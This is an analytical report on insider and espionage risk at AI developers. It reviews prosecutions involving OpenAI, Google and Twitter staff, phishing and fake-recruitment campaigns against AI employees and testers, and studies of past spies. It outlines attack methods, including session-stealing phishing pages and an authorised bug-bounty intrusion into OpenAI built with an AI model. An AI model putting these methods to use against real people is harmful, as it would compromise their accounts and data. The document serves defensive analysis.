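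In the messages prosecutors quote, the royal offers the engineer a job. The royal wanted him to leave OpenAI, whereas an intelligence service that wanted a source there would normally want him to stay. Saudi Arabia is also openly spending heavily on AI, including HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI. It would be surprising if nobody in the kingdom had tried to hire a Saudi engineer from OpenAI.

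The queries about the Saudi ministry and HUMAIN are harder to dismiss. The information they sought would be useful to Saudi officials negotiating with OpenAI, but also to an engineer who hoped to work for the Saudi side and wanted something to offer. The military official's tickets show that someone in the Saudi state was willing to help the family, perhaps only after hearing of the arrest.

Evidence of instructions, payment for information, or a recording sent to a Saudi official would make these explanations much easier to tell apart. Prosecutors have announced no such evidence. A conviction on the present charge would establish that Alfozan secretly recorded his colleagues, or tried to, but not whether anyone had asked him to.

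### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding's case has gone further, and the court has ruled directly on how much a connection to a foreign country proves. Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His work gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models.

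On 21 May 2022 he began to upload internal files to a personal Google Cloud account, and continued for about a year. Estimates of the amount differ because they count different things. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000, while the evidence at trial concerned over 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

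Within weeks of the first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young technology company in China. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which planned to build systems for training large models. He did not tell Google about Rongshu or Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 described Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Late that year Ding applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits technology specialists.

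#### How Google found out

Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as a company's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). Google then checked surveillance footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office, making it look as if Ding were at work while he was in China.

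According to the indictment, Google had an earlier warning at the start of December, when it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while in China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. Google did not search its logs of his older activity until after the news from Beijing, when it found the uploads that had begun 19 months earlier.

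#### Fourteen counts, then seven

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft, as the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced. A new indictment in February 2025 raised the trade-secret counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, one for each category of secrets. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him of all fourteen counts, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

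Theft and economic espionage can involve the same files but differ in who is meant to benefit. For theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which can include the defendant's own start-up, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body or person acting for one.

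Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The dates seem important because Ding's application to the Shanghai programme, which is among the most direct evidence that he was interested in the state's help, came months after the uploads in question.

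Chhabria left the seven theft convictions in place. The jury had rejected arguments by Ding's lawyers that many of the documents were available to a large number of Google employees and contractors, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them.

On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but the sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, which Chhabria found too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, restitution of more than $189,000 and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

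Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The sanctions are an executive branch decision and don't restore the espionage convictions or show that the entities worked for Chinese intelligence.

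Ding's case is therefore good evidence that an employee can take valuable AI knowledge for a foreign venture over a long period, but much weaker evidence of recruitment. On the proven facts, he acted on his own initiative and for commercial reasons. China might still have gained from Zhisuan, and Google's loss would have been just as large whether or not he was recruited.

### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

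The strongest proof that a foreign government has used employees of an American technology company comes from a case about Twitter users' personal data. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the service running. Prosecutors said neither man needed to see users' private details for his job, but Twitter's systems gave both men access to them.

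Saudi officials wanted to know who was behind anonymous accounts that criticised the kingdom. According to prosecutors, an aide to a member of the royal family gave Abouammo a luxury watch in late 2014 and later sent him large payments through a relative's bank account. Abouammo looked up contact details for critics' accounts. Alzabarah started his own searches in May 2015 and looked through the data of more than 6,000 users.

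The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah. The company questioned him in December 2015, took his laptop and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. American prosecutors charged both men in 2019, almost four years later, and Alzabarah has never stood trial.

Abouammo had left Twitter in 2015 and was still in the United States. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a foreign government's agent without notifying the Attorney General, and of related offences including money laundering and falsifying records. It acquitted him of several fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison that December.

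The law on foreign agents applies to someone who agrees to act under a foreign government's direction or control. The verdict therefore covers such an agreement, which is missing from the public evidence against Alfozan, who faced no foreign-agent charge in November. The case also shows that an intelligence service may need little from its source. Abouammo didn't have to remove a large file or understand an advanced technology, since a telephone number could be enough to identify a dissident.

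Prosecutors cited Alzabarah's departure when they argued for keeping Alfozan in jail. The departure is a relevant precedent for flight risk, because Alzabarah was a Saudi employee of an American technology company who left before prosecutors could charge him and didn't come back. It has little bearing on whether Alfozan worked for Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government recruited two people at one company in 2015 and may well have tried again elsewhere, but the earlier case doesn't show whom it approached.

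### The cases compared

| | Alfozan, OpenAI | Ding, Google | Abouammo and Alzabarah, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Executives' conversations (alleged) | Designs of AI chips and computing systems | Private details of users |
| Outside contact | Saudi royal and officials | Chinese start-ups; application to a state talent programme | Saudi officials |
| First known exposure | Staff found a recorder | Google noticed a late upload, then learned of a conference talk | Intelligence officials reportedly warned Twitter |
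| Main charges | Intercepting oral communications | Trade-secret theft and economic espionage | Acting as agents of a foreign government |
| Outcome | Not-guilty plea; trial due January 2027 | Seven theft convictions stand; appeal pending | Abouammo convicted in 2022; Alzabarah fled in 2015 |
| Proof of work for a state | None presented | Judge found it insufficient | Jury found it for Abouammo only |

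The public record does not show that a check at hiring raised concerns in any of these cases. All four men had passed whatever checks their employers made, and at least three of them had outside dealings that began or grew after they were hired. For Ding and Alzabarah, company records later showed a long series of searches or uploads. Such records can establish what an insider did once somebody has a reason to look, but they are less useful if nobody looks or if the company accepts the employee's explanation, as Google did at first.

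The people in these cases also differ too much for a simple profile to be useful. Abouammo, the one man a jury found to be a foreign agent, was an American citizen, so even the strictest rules some people want for foreign staff would not have applied to him. He took gifts and money, Ding was building his own business, and Alfozan was well paid.

### What prosecutions can't show

We can't tell from three cases how often this happens. A case becomes public only if someone notices and reports the conduct and prosecutors decide they can prove a crime. A company may prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly, and prosecutors may drop a charge rather than reveal how an intelligence agency learned of the conduct.

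The expected number of defendants is the number of insiders who help an outside party, multiplied by the share who are noticed and the share of those who face public charges. The three cases have four defendants, although for Alfozan and Ding the link to a state is unproven. Counting all four, which is generous, implies about ten insiders if half are noticed and 80% of those are charged, or about 200 if the shares are 10% and 20%. Both pairs of shares are invented, and the court records give no reason to prefer either.

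The defendants' behavior is probably also unrepresentative. The evidence against them includes a recorder behind a television, a speech to investors, and thousands of logged searches and uploads. Someone who remembers a training technique and describes it to a friend over dinner leaves no such evidence, and an intelligence service with trained officers would try hard to keep its sources from leaving any. Courts are therefore likely to see more of the careless insiders than of the careful ones, and more cases involving copied files than cases involving conversations.

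The choice of charge is also an imperfect guide to what happened. Prosecutors usually pick offences they can prove in open court, so they may bring a plain interception charge even when they suspect something more serious. The lack of an espionage charge against Alfozan therefore doesn't prove that he had no handler, though this is no reason to assume he had one. The prosecutors' concession is stronger evidence than the missing charge, because they made it after searching his home and devices, and while arguing that he should stay in jail.

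A foreign tie is weak evidence of spying because many innocent people have one. Suppose that 300 of a company's 3,000 employees discuss jobs with officials or state-backed firms in another country, and that three of those 300 are the company's only spies. Learning that an employee had such discussions would raise the chance that they are a spy from 0.1% to 1%, but 297 of the 300 would still be innocent. Secret payments or instructions are much better evidence because few innocent employees receive them.

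None of the cases has been shown to involve early access to a dangerous capability. The secrets in the Twitter case were users' identities. Ding took designs for the machines Google uses to train models. Those designs could help a rival build better models but wouldn't by themselves let anyone attack a computer system or design a weapon. Alfozan's case comes closest, because executives may well have discussed unreleased models in a room used for research and product plans. But prosecutors haven't said publicly that any recording contains such a discussion, and OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed model weights.

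## Recorded approaches to AI staff and security researchers

Failed recruitment attempts rarely end in court, but they may leave behind an email, a false profile or a malicious file. Security companies study these traces and publish their findings, as AI developers and government agencies sometimes do. Their reports cover many more attempts than the court cases do, but few of their claims have been tested in court.

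### Phishing

In spear phishing, an attacker sends individually chosen people messages meant to trick them into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. In the best-documented case against an AI developer's staff, a group known as SweetSpecter emailed a small number of OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses in 2024. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with a problem. Anyone who opened the attached file would have seen a list of ChatGPT error messages while a program called SugarGh0st RAT started in the background. The program would have let the attacker run commands, take screenshots and copy files.

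OpenAI said its security systems had kept the emails out of work inboxes. It said the attempts failed but didn't explain what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses, which an employer's filters don't normally cover. OpenAI learned of the campaign in May 2024 from an outside source whose security team had seen the emails. It didn't name the source, as The Washington Times (2024) noted. The source was probably Proofpoint, the security company that supplied OpenAI's picture of the email.

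Proofpoint had published its own account that May. The company counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, and thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. The two accounts are consistent, but if Proofpoint was the source of the tip, they are not independent evidence.

OpenAI then found that the same group was probably using ChatGPT. People using accounts on the group's infrastructure had asked about software flaws and about attachment names that filters wouldn't block, and had requested new versions of a job recruitment message. The last request suggests that the group also used job offers as bait.

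A more recent campaign targeted people who study AI policy. In February 2026, a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude. From 8 July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that the group invited people to join a fictitious advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report on export controls.

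The first emails contained no links, so email filters had little to detect. Only people who replied got a link to a fake Microsoft login page. The page passed the victim's password and one-time code to the real Microsoft service and captured the logged-in session. One-time codes therefore don't protect against this attack, but a hardware key that checks the site's address should.

The targets worked at think tanks, law firms and universities, and Proofpoint found no confirmed breach, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Шпионы под маской Anthropic* (2026). Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted to better understand American AI policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, also describes the targets as policy researchers. Few policy researchers can use an unreleased model. But the February email would be even more convincing to an outside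 tester than to a policy analyst, because testers expect AI companies to ask them for feedback.

Over three days in April 2026, attackers posing as Anthropic emailed people at more than 2,000 organisations and claimed that the recipients' Claude accounts had broken the rules. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) found that 56% of the targets were in information technology and 8% in financial services. Given the number of organisations, the attackers were probably using a popular brand to collect whatever accounts they could, so the campaign is weak evidence of interest in AI. The SweetSpecter emails are better evidence because they went to few people, all apparently connected to the same organisation.

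### False collaboration

In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks state-backed hackers, described a campaign against people who look for software flaws. The attackers first built a reputation by running a research blog and several Twitter accounts, writing about flaws that were already public, and posting videos of attacks they claimed to have developed. At least one video was fake, and when viewers noticed, the attackers used a second account to defend it.

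The attackers then asked researchers whether they would like to work together on a flaw. Those who agreed received a programming project with a hidden malicious component, which ran when they built the code. Other victims had malware on their machines soon after visiting the blog, even though their browsers and operating systems were up to date.

Google reported a second campaign in September 2023 and thought the same people were probably responsible. In one case they talked with a researcher for months on X, then moved the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Once the researcher had good reason to see them as a colleague, they sent a file that exploited a zero-day flaw in a popular program.

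Google attributed both campaigns to North Korean government-backed hackers. Microsoft, which tracked the first campaign separately, was highly confident that a North Korean state group was behind it. Neither company published a full count of the victims.

These victims resemble outside testers more closely than any other group in the public record. Vulnerability researchers often work alone or in small teams, on machines that no large employer monitors. They run unfamiliar code as part of the job and often collaborate with people they have never met. They also hold unpublished flaws that a state can use at once. A biologist who tests an unsafeguarded model at home shares most of these habits, but would more likely open an unfamiliar dataset or draft paper than run unfamiliar code. An attacker who took over the biologist's computer could read the test results and perhaps query the model through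 the biologist's account.

### False employment

North Korea also places workers inside foreign companies under invented or stolen identities. The worker applies for a remote job as an American and passes a video interview. The company posts a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it online so the worker can control it from abroad. One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, took part in a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 American companies and earned about $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

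North Koreans who take jobs under false identities usually do so to earn wages for their government, but they also gain an employee's access. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired one as a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews, reference checks and a background check, which found nothing because the identity belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 discovered the deception only when the new employee's laptop began to load malware. The company said it lost no data.

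The closest confirmed case at an AI company involves a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. In June 2025, the US Department of Justice said that someone overseas had used such a scheme to access the contractor's files, including technical data under military export controls. Neither the contractor nor KnowBe4 develops frontier models.

The scheme works best for fully remote jobs, so an AI developer's contractors are probably more exposed to it than its research staff. Someone who rates a model's answers or attacks its safeguards through a data-work platform may never meet anyone from the developer. They would normally have no access to the weights but might see an unreleased model.

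### Professional networks and academia

Intelligence services can also approach people under their real names and pay for their time. In August 2025, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which leads American work against foreign spying, warned universities that China tries to recruit American experts in AI, quantum technology, semiconductors and other fields. Its bulletin, *Safeguarding Academia*, describes a South Korean consulting firm that advertised for American semiconductor experts and offered them more than $300 an hour to advise clients it didn't name. The firm was a front for the Chinese military.

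Expert networks are harder to judge because most of their business is legitimate. These companies connect specialists with clients who want to learn about an industry, often concealing the client's identity. In fiscal year 2023, some offered paid consultations to employees of American defence contractors and occasionally sent lists of questions whose answers would have included export-controlled information. Many of the networks were in friendly countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada, so the caller's location was not a reliable warning sign.

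Intelligence services approach some people to help find other targets. Chinese intelligence recruited Ji Chaoqun before he left to study in the United States, then had him gather information on American aerospace engineers it might recruit. An AI company's list of testers would also help an intelligence service find targets. The NCSC also describes a Michigan engineering professor whose new student claimed to come from a civilian institution in China but actually belonged to a college for military officers. She pressed him for sensitive details of his work.

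The bulletin lists several signs of elicitation: a professional contact who asks for information beyond the scope of a contract, a request to move the conversation off official channels, and an acquaintance who knows a surprising amount about someone's work. Innocent people do all of these things too. An academic who asks a tester how an unreleased model performed may just be curious, but the tester shouldn't answer either way.

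MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2021 that false profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British people on professional networks over five years. In October 2023, its director general, Ken McCallum, said Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 British people online. MI5 didn't say how many worked on AI or how many had given anything away. A service can easily create false profiles and send thousands of messages while recruiting very few people.

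The American bulletin also treats lawful behaviour as part of the threat. It counts "talent poaching" as a danger even when a scientist accepts a better job, although it acknowledges that joining a foreign talent programme is not in itself illegal. One of its examples of harm is a Chinese advance in nuclear power that drew on publicly available American research. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist it describes at length, was convicted of lying about his Chinese contract and failing to report income, not of passing on secrets. None of its cases involves an AI developer. The Saudi royal's messages to Alfozan at OpenAI would fit the bulletin's idea of poaching, but a job offer is weak evidence of espionage.

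### Taking over an employee's account

An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access without having to persuade them of anything. In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI did this at OpenAI. Their test was authorised under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

The researchers began with OpenAI's public forum, which ran on another company's software and had an out-of-date component. With Claude's help, they took control of the forum's server and found login tokens, including some that belonged to OpenAI employees. Because OpenAI had misconfigured its single sign-on system, the forum tokens also opened the employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those accounts was connected to OpenAI's main code repository, where the researchers proposed a harmless change as proof. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours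 of their report and paid them $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*.

Accounts of the incident disagree on some points. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates it to June, but the successful attack used Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in late July. Hacktron said it had neither studied nor downloaded OpenAI's source code. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (第一财经, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review found the researchers had read a limited amount of private code and data about it. Both statements could be true if the researchers opened a few files to check their access and then stopped.

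It is also unclear how much a spy could have learned. In a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. People familiar with OpenAI's systems also said that the code repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains no model weights.

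The employees whose accounts Hacktron used were unwitting insiders only in the loosest sense. They hadn't opened an attachment or answered a stranger, so training them to recognise phishing would have made no difference. Narrower access would have helped, because the damage from a stolen account depends on what its owner can see. OpenAI has since narrowed what forum tokens can do, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

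The incident also strengthens the argument that a state may not need to recruit anyone. Three people with AI subscriptions got in within 72 hours, whereas RAND describes a typical intelligence agency's operation as having a hundred specialists and a year. Unlike ordinary customers, the three had a version of Claude with looser cyber restrictions for approved researchers. A state-linked group would have to obtain that access by deception or use another model.

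In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic records of user accounts. In the reply reported by Reuters, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the claim about Slack.

### How far to trust the attributions

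| Method and case | Known targets | Who was responsible | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: SweetSpecter, 2024 | Fewer than ten people | Suspected China-based group | OpenAI says "likely", citing an unnamed source |
| Phishing: TA419, 2026 | AI policy experts, number unpublished | China-aligned group | Proofpoint's analysis |
| False collaboration, 2021 and 2023 | Vulnerability researchers, number unpublished | North Korean state hackers | Google for both; Microsoft agrees on the first |
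| False employment: Chapman scheme | More than 300 companies | North Korean workers | Criminal conviction of an American helper |
| Professional networks, UK | More than 20,000 people | Chinese agents | MI5 estimate; evidence not public |
| Account takeover: Hacktron, 2026 | Several OpenAI employees | Hacktron | Its own report, which OpenAI confirmed |

Analysts usually attribute an approach in two steps, first connecting messages, web domains and malware to a single group and then connecting that group to a government. The public evidence tends to be better for the first step. TA419 registers its domains through the same company, hides them behind the same network and often models them on file-sharing sites. Many others use those services, but these patterns and the shared style of the messages together make it plausible that one group sent them all.

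None of this identifies a government. RBC-Ukraine reports that Proofpoint considered the group state-backed because its targets clearly matched Beijing's strategic interests. That inference is reasonable, but citing the campaign as proof that Beijing is interested in AI experts would then be circular. Proofpoint may also have evidence that it withholds to avoid helping the attackers. The Chinese government routinely denies such accusations, but its denials are weak evidence because it would deny true accusations too.

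Victims can also get attribution wrong in the other direction. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the hacker was an individual with no government ties. It told its staff and board but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked there, argued that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. He may well have been right about the weakness, but it doesn't show that this hacker was a spy.

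The 2023 breach became public only through later press reports, so other approaches have probably stayed secret. Companies may also fail to recognise an approach when they see only their own part of it. OpenAI, for example, discovered SweetSpecter only after a tip. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most to secure AI. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. The paper also recommends that governments share classified intelligence with AI companies, which might let a company connect one odd email with a known campaign.

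### Was anyone approached because of early access?

No public case shows that a state-linked actor approached someone because they had early access to a restricted model. SweetSpecter comes closest, since it emailed people connected with a leading developer and Proofpoint thought it wanted non-public information. But its message asked for help with ChatGPT, a public product, and the attackers might have been satisfied with access to any employee's computer. TA419 targeted policy experts, and the North Korean campaigns targeted people who knew about software flaws.

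An email that mentioned an unannounced model, or a series of approaches to people on a confidential list of testers, would be much stronger evidence. The choice of targets could also be evidence. Suppose 10% of a company's employees can use an unsafeguarded model and a campaign reaches ten employees. If the attackers chose targets without regard to access, one of them would have it on average, and the chance that four or more did would be about 1.3%. Four such targets would therefore be suspicious, though the attackers might just have written to the best-known researchers, who are also more likely to have access. OpenAI has not said what jobs SweetSpecter's targets held, so outsiders can't make even this rough comparison.

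## Studies of past insiders and tests of screening

Single cases can mislead, so researchers have collected records of hundreds of known insiders and looked for patterns in who they were and how they began. Others have tested the tools that organisations use to find insiders or teach staff to resist manipulation. The records come mostly from governments and ordinary businesses, the largest trial of phishing training took place at a hospital system, and none of the main studies concerns AI companies.

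### How past insiders began

In Britain's best-known study of insiders, from 2013, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which then advised companies on protective security, examined more than 120 cases. According to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, the aim was to learn how and why the acts occurred and what could have prevented them. About 76% of the insiders acted on their own initiative after taking the job, and only about 6% had joined intending to abuse their access. Money was the most common motive, at 47%, followed by ideology at 20%. *Understanding insider threats*, a guide from CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), also emphasises employees who meant no harm when they joined but whose loyalties later changed.

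The figure for infiltrators is probably too low, because a trained agent is harder to catch than a clerk who starts selling customer records. CPNI also counted many kinds of wrongdoing, including corruption and fraud, so most of the insiders it studied weren't spies.

The American records deal with spying more directly. The US Defense Department founded PERSEREC, a research centre on personnel security, after the Navy radioman John Walker was caught in 1985. Walker had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades. PERSEREC's fourth study of espionage, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), examines 209 US citizens who committed or attempted espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015, and groups them by the year they began.

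| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Recruited by a friend or relative | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Had money as a motive | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Most of the spies in the latest group volunteered, often by contacting an embassy. Of the 66 people whose route is known, foreign intelligence services recruited only 16, and friends or relatives recruited 11. Teaching a company's staff to recognise a stranger's approach therefore prepares them for a minority of the known cases. It can also be hard to tell a recruit from a plant. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, may have met her recruiters as a student in Madrid, years before she took the job.

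Money mattered less in the latest group than before, and 68% of these spies received no payment. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22%, followed closely by resentment and the wish to please someone. A check for debts or unexplained wealth would miss many of these people.

The fall in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, may partly reflect long careers that haven't been discovered yet. Investigators have had decades to find people who began spying in 1960, but someone who began in 2009 and was still spying undetected in 2015 isn't in the data.

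In the latest group, 44% held no current security clearance when they began. They relied on accomplices, theft, memory, or documents kept from an earlier job. Jeffrey Charlton and Brian Orr, for example, had both collected their material while they still had the right to see it. Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, was unhappy with his early-retirement terms in 1989 and took papers on the Navy's stealth and anti-submarine programmes with him. He later offered them for $100,000 to buyers who turned out to be from the FBI. Orr, who worked on the network that controls American military satellites, retired after losing his access in 2011 and sold training material and technical data to an undercover agent for $5,000.

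### Theft on the way out

Carnegie Mellon University's insider threat centre found the same pattern in the theft of companies' intellectual property. In more than 70% of its cases, the insider took the material within 30 days of announcing a resignation, according to Dark Reading's *Data Security*, a 2013 article on Verizon's annual study of data breaches. A company that can't check everyone could therefore start with the recent downloads of people who have just given notice.

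Such a review can still miss a lot. Linwei Ding made most of his uploads at Google more than seven months before he resigned, so a review of his last 30 days would have found only the late upload that Google already knew about. A review going back two years would have found all of the uploads.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers a larger dataset of about 1,100 insiders, a total implied by its percentages. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 insiders (14.0%), and competitors had recruited or induced 29. Some 21.3% had colluded with an outsider in some way, and 11.5% had worked with another insider.

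The 14% is much lower than the 41% of Herbig's recent spies who were recruited, mainly because the two datasets contain different crimes. Carnegie Mellon's includes a lot of fraud, which an employee can commit alone, while a spy needs someone to receive the information. An AI company faces both kinds of crime. An engineer who copies training code for his own start-up resembles the Carnegie Mellon cases, and a tester who answers a foreign official's questions resembles Herbig's.

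### The critical path

Case records can also suggest the order in which things go wrong. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe a sequence that recurs in espionage, sabotage and workplace violence. It has four elements:

1. **Predispositions.** The person arrives with a vulnerability, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, great difficulty in getting along with others, or ties to people with opposing interests.
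2. **Stressors.** Something puts pressure on that vulnerability, for example a bereavement, a debt or a bad performance review.
3. **Concerning behaviours.** Colleagues or managers see signs of trouble, such as arguments, absences, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
4. **Problematic organisational responses.** The employer does nothing, investigates badly, or reacts so harshly that it makes matters worse.

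The risk grows as these elements accumulate. Very few employees experience all four, and good management or other favourable circumstances can still keep someone from doing harm.

One example is Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified files in 2010. Before enlisting, Manning had long-standing psychological problems and ties to hackers, and had been through family disruption, bullying and job losses. In the Army, Manning was reprimanded for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube and reacted violently to counselling about poor performance. The Army disregarded a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Manning and psychological advice against deployment. After a violent episode and a demotion, it took away Manning's weapon but not Manning's access to classified systems.

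The model draws on an unpublished 2010 Carnegie Mellon analysis, in which 92% of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before they gave a foreign government protected information. About 80% of the offenders had already come to their employer's attention for troubling behaviour. The model also draws on another study from that year, which found that 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol.

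These figures lack a comparison with everyone else. Most people have had a poor review, a difficult boss or a stressful workplace at some point. If 60% of ordinary employees had such an event over the same period, having had one would make a person only about one and a half times as likely as average to be an insider (0.92 ÷ 0.60). Investigators also search a spy's past far more thoroughly than anyone searches an innocent colleague's, so they find more trouble.

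Carnegie Mellon's later data fit the model less well. Only 51 of the roughly 1,100 insiders, or 4.6%, showed signs of being disgruntled. Case files may leave such signs out, and people who commit fraud may simply want money. But the share is low enough to suggest that the model describes some kinds of insider better than others. Shaw and Sellers also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This claim is hard to test, because people will conclude from the act itself that the person wasn't well adjusted.

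The paper describes the science as being in its infancy and its predictive power as not well established, and it doesn't claim that the model can pick out future offenders. It recommends using the model to decide which existing concerns deserve attention first, perhaps with a running score for each person. *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, a later account by Shaw, adds "crime scripts", the steps that accompany the act itself.

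An employer has the most control over the fourth element. One chief information officer lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and attacked the company's computers several years later. He said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way. In a study of sabotage against computer systems in critical infrastructure, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the attacks. Companies should still dismiss people when they have good reason to, but they should end the person's access at the same time and treat them decently.

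The article, published in a CIA journal, suggests that officers who recruit foreign agents could use the same risk score to judge how susceptible a target is. A list of an AI company's most troubled employees would be just as useful to a foreign service, so the company should guard it as carefully as its technical secrets.

### How far the records apply to AI researchers

Herbig's spies differ from AI researchers in several ways. They were all American citizens, so the study would have left out Ding and Alfozan even if they had committed classic espionage, and it can't be used to compare citizens with foreign staff. Of those who began after 1990, 84% were at least 30 and half were 40 or older. Most handled government information marked as classified, whereas a researcher at an AI company may carry a valuable, unmarked training technique in their head.

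An AI researcher can often get a large raise by taking their knowledge to a competitor, whereas a Navy radioman could not legally sell his to anyone. Because AI researchers change jobs frequently, resignation is also a weaker warning sign. If a fifth of a company's 3,000 employees leave each year, the 30-day rule applies to 600 people, nearly all of whom are just changing jobs.

High pay probably offers only limited protection. It makes a small bribe unattractive but does little about loyalty, coercion, resentment or political conviction. In Herbig's latest group, 68% received no payment, so a lack of financial need would not have ruled them out as spies.

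The person in Herbig's study who most resembles an academic tester is John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked on plasma technology for military drones under an Air Force contract that barred foreign nationals from the research. Despite a warning that he was breaking the law, he brought in two promising graduate students, one from China and one from Iran. He also emailed documents to contacts in China and took other documents there to present his findings. He received a four-year sentence. Nothing in Herbig's account suggests that a handler directed him. He behaved much as professors normally do, but on a project where the normal rules didn't apply. An outside expert testing an unreleased model could make the same mistake.

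The findings about timing apply to AI researchers better than the percentages do. Britain's cases, Herbig's and the court cases at technology companies all include people who did nothing wrong for years before something changed, and there is no obvious reason AI researchers would be an exception. The share of insiders who volunteer depends on who wants the information, how easily people can sell it and which crimes a study counts, all of which differ in AI.

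### The polygraph

A polygraph records physical reactions, such as changes in heart rate, while a person answers questions, and an examiner looks for reactions that might indicate lying. American intelligence agencies have used polygraphs to screen staff for decades, and independent reviewers have studied them more thoroughly than any other screening test.

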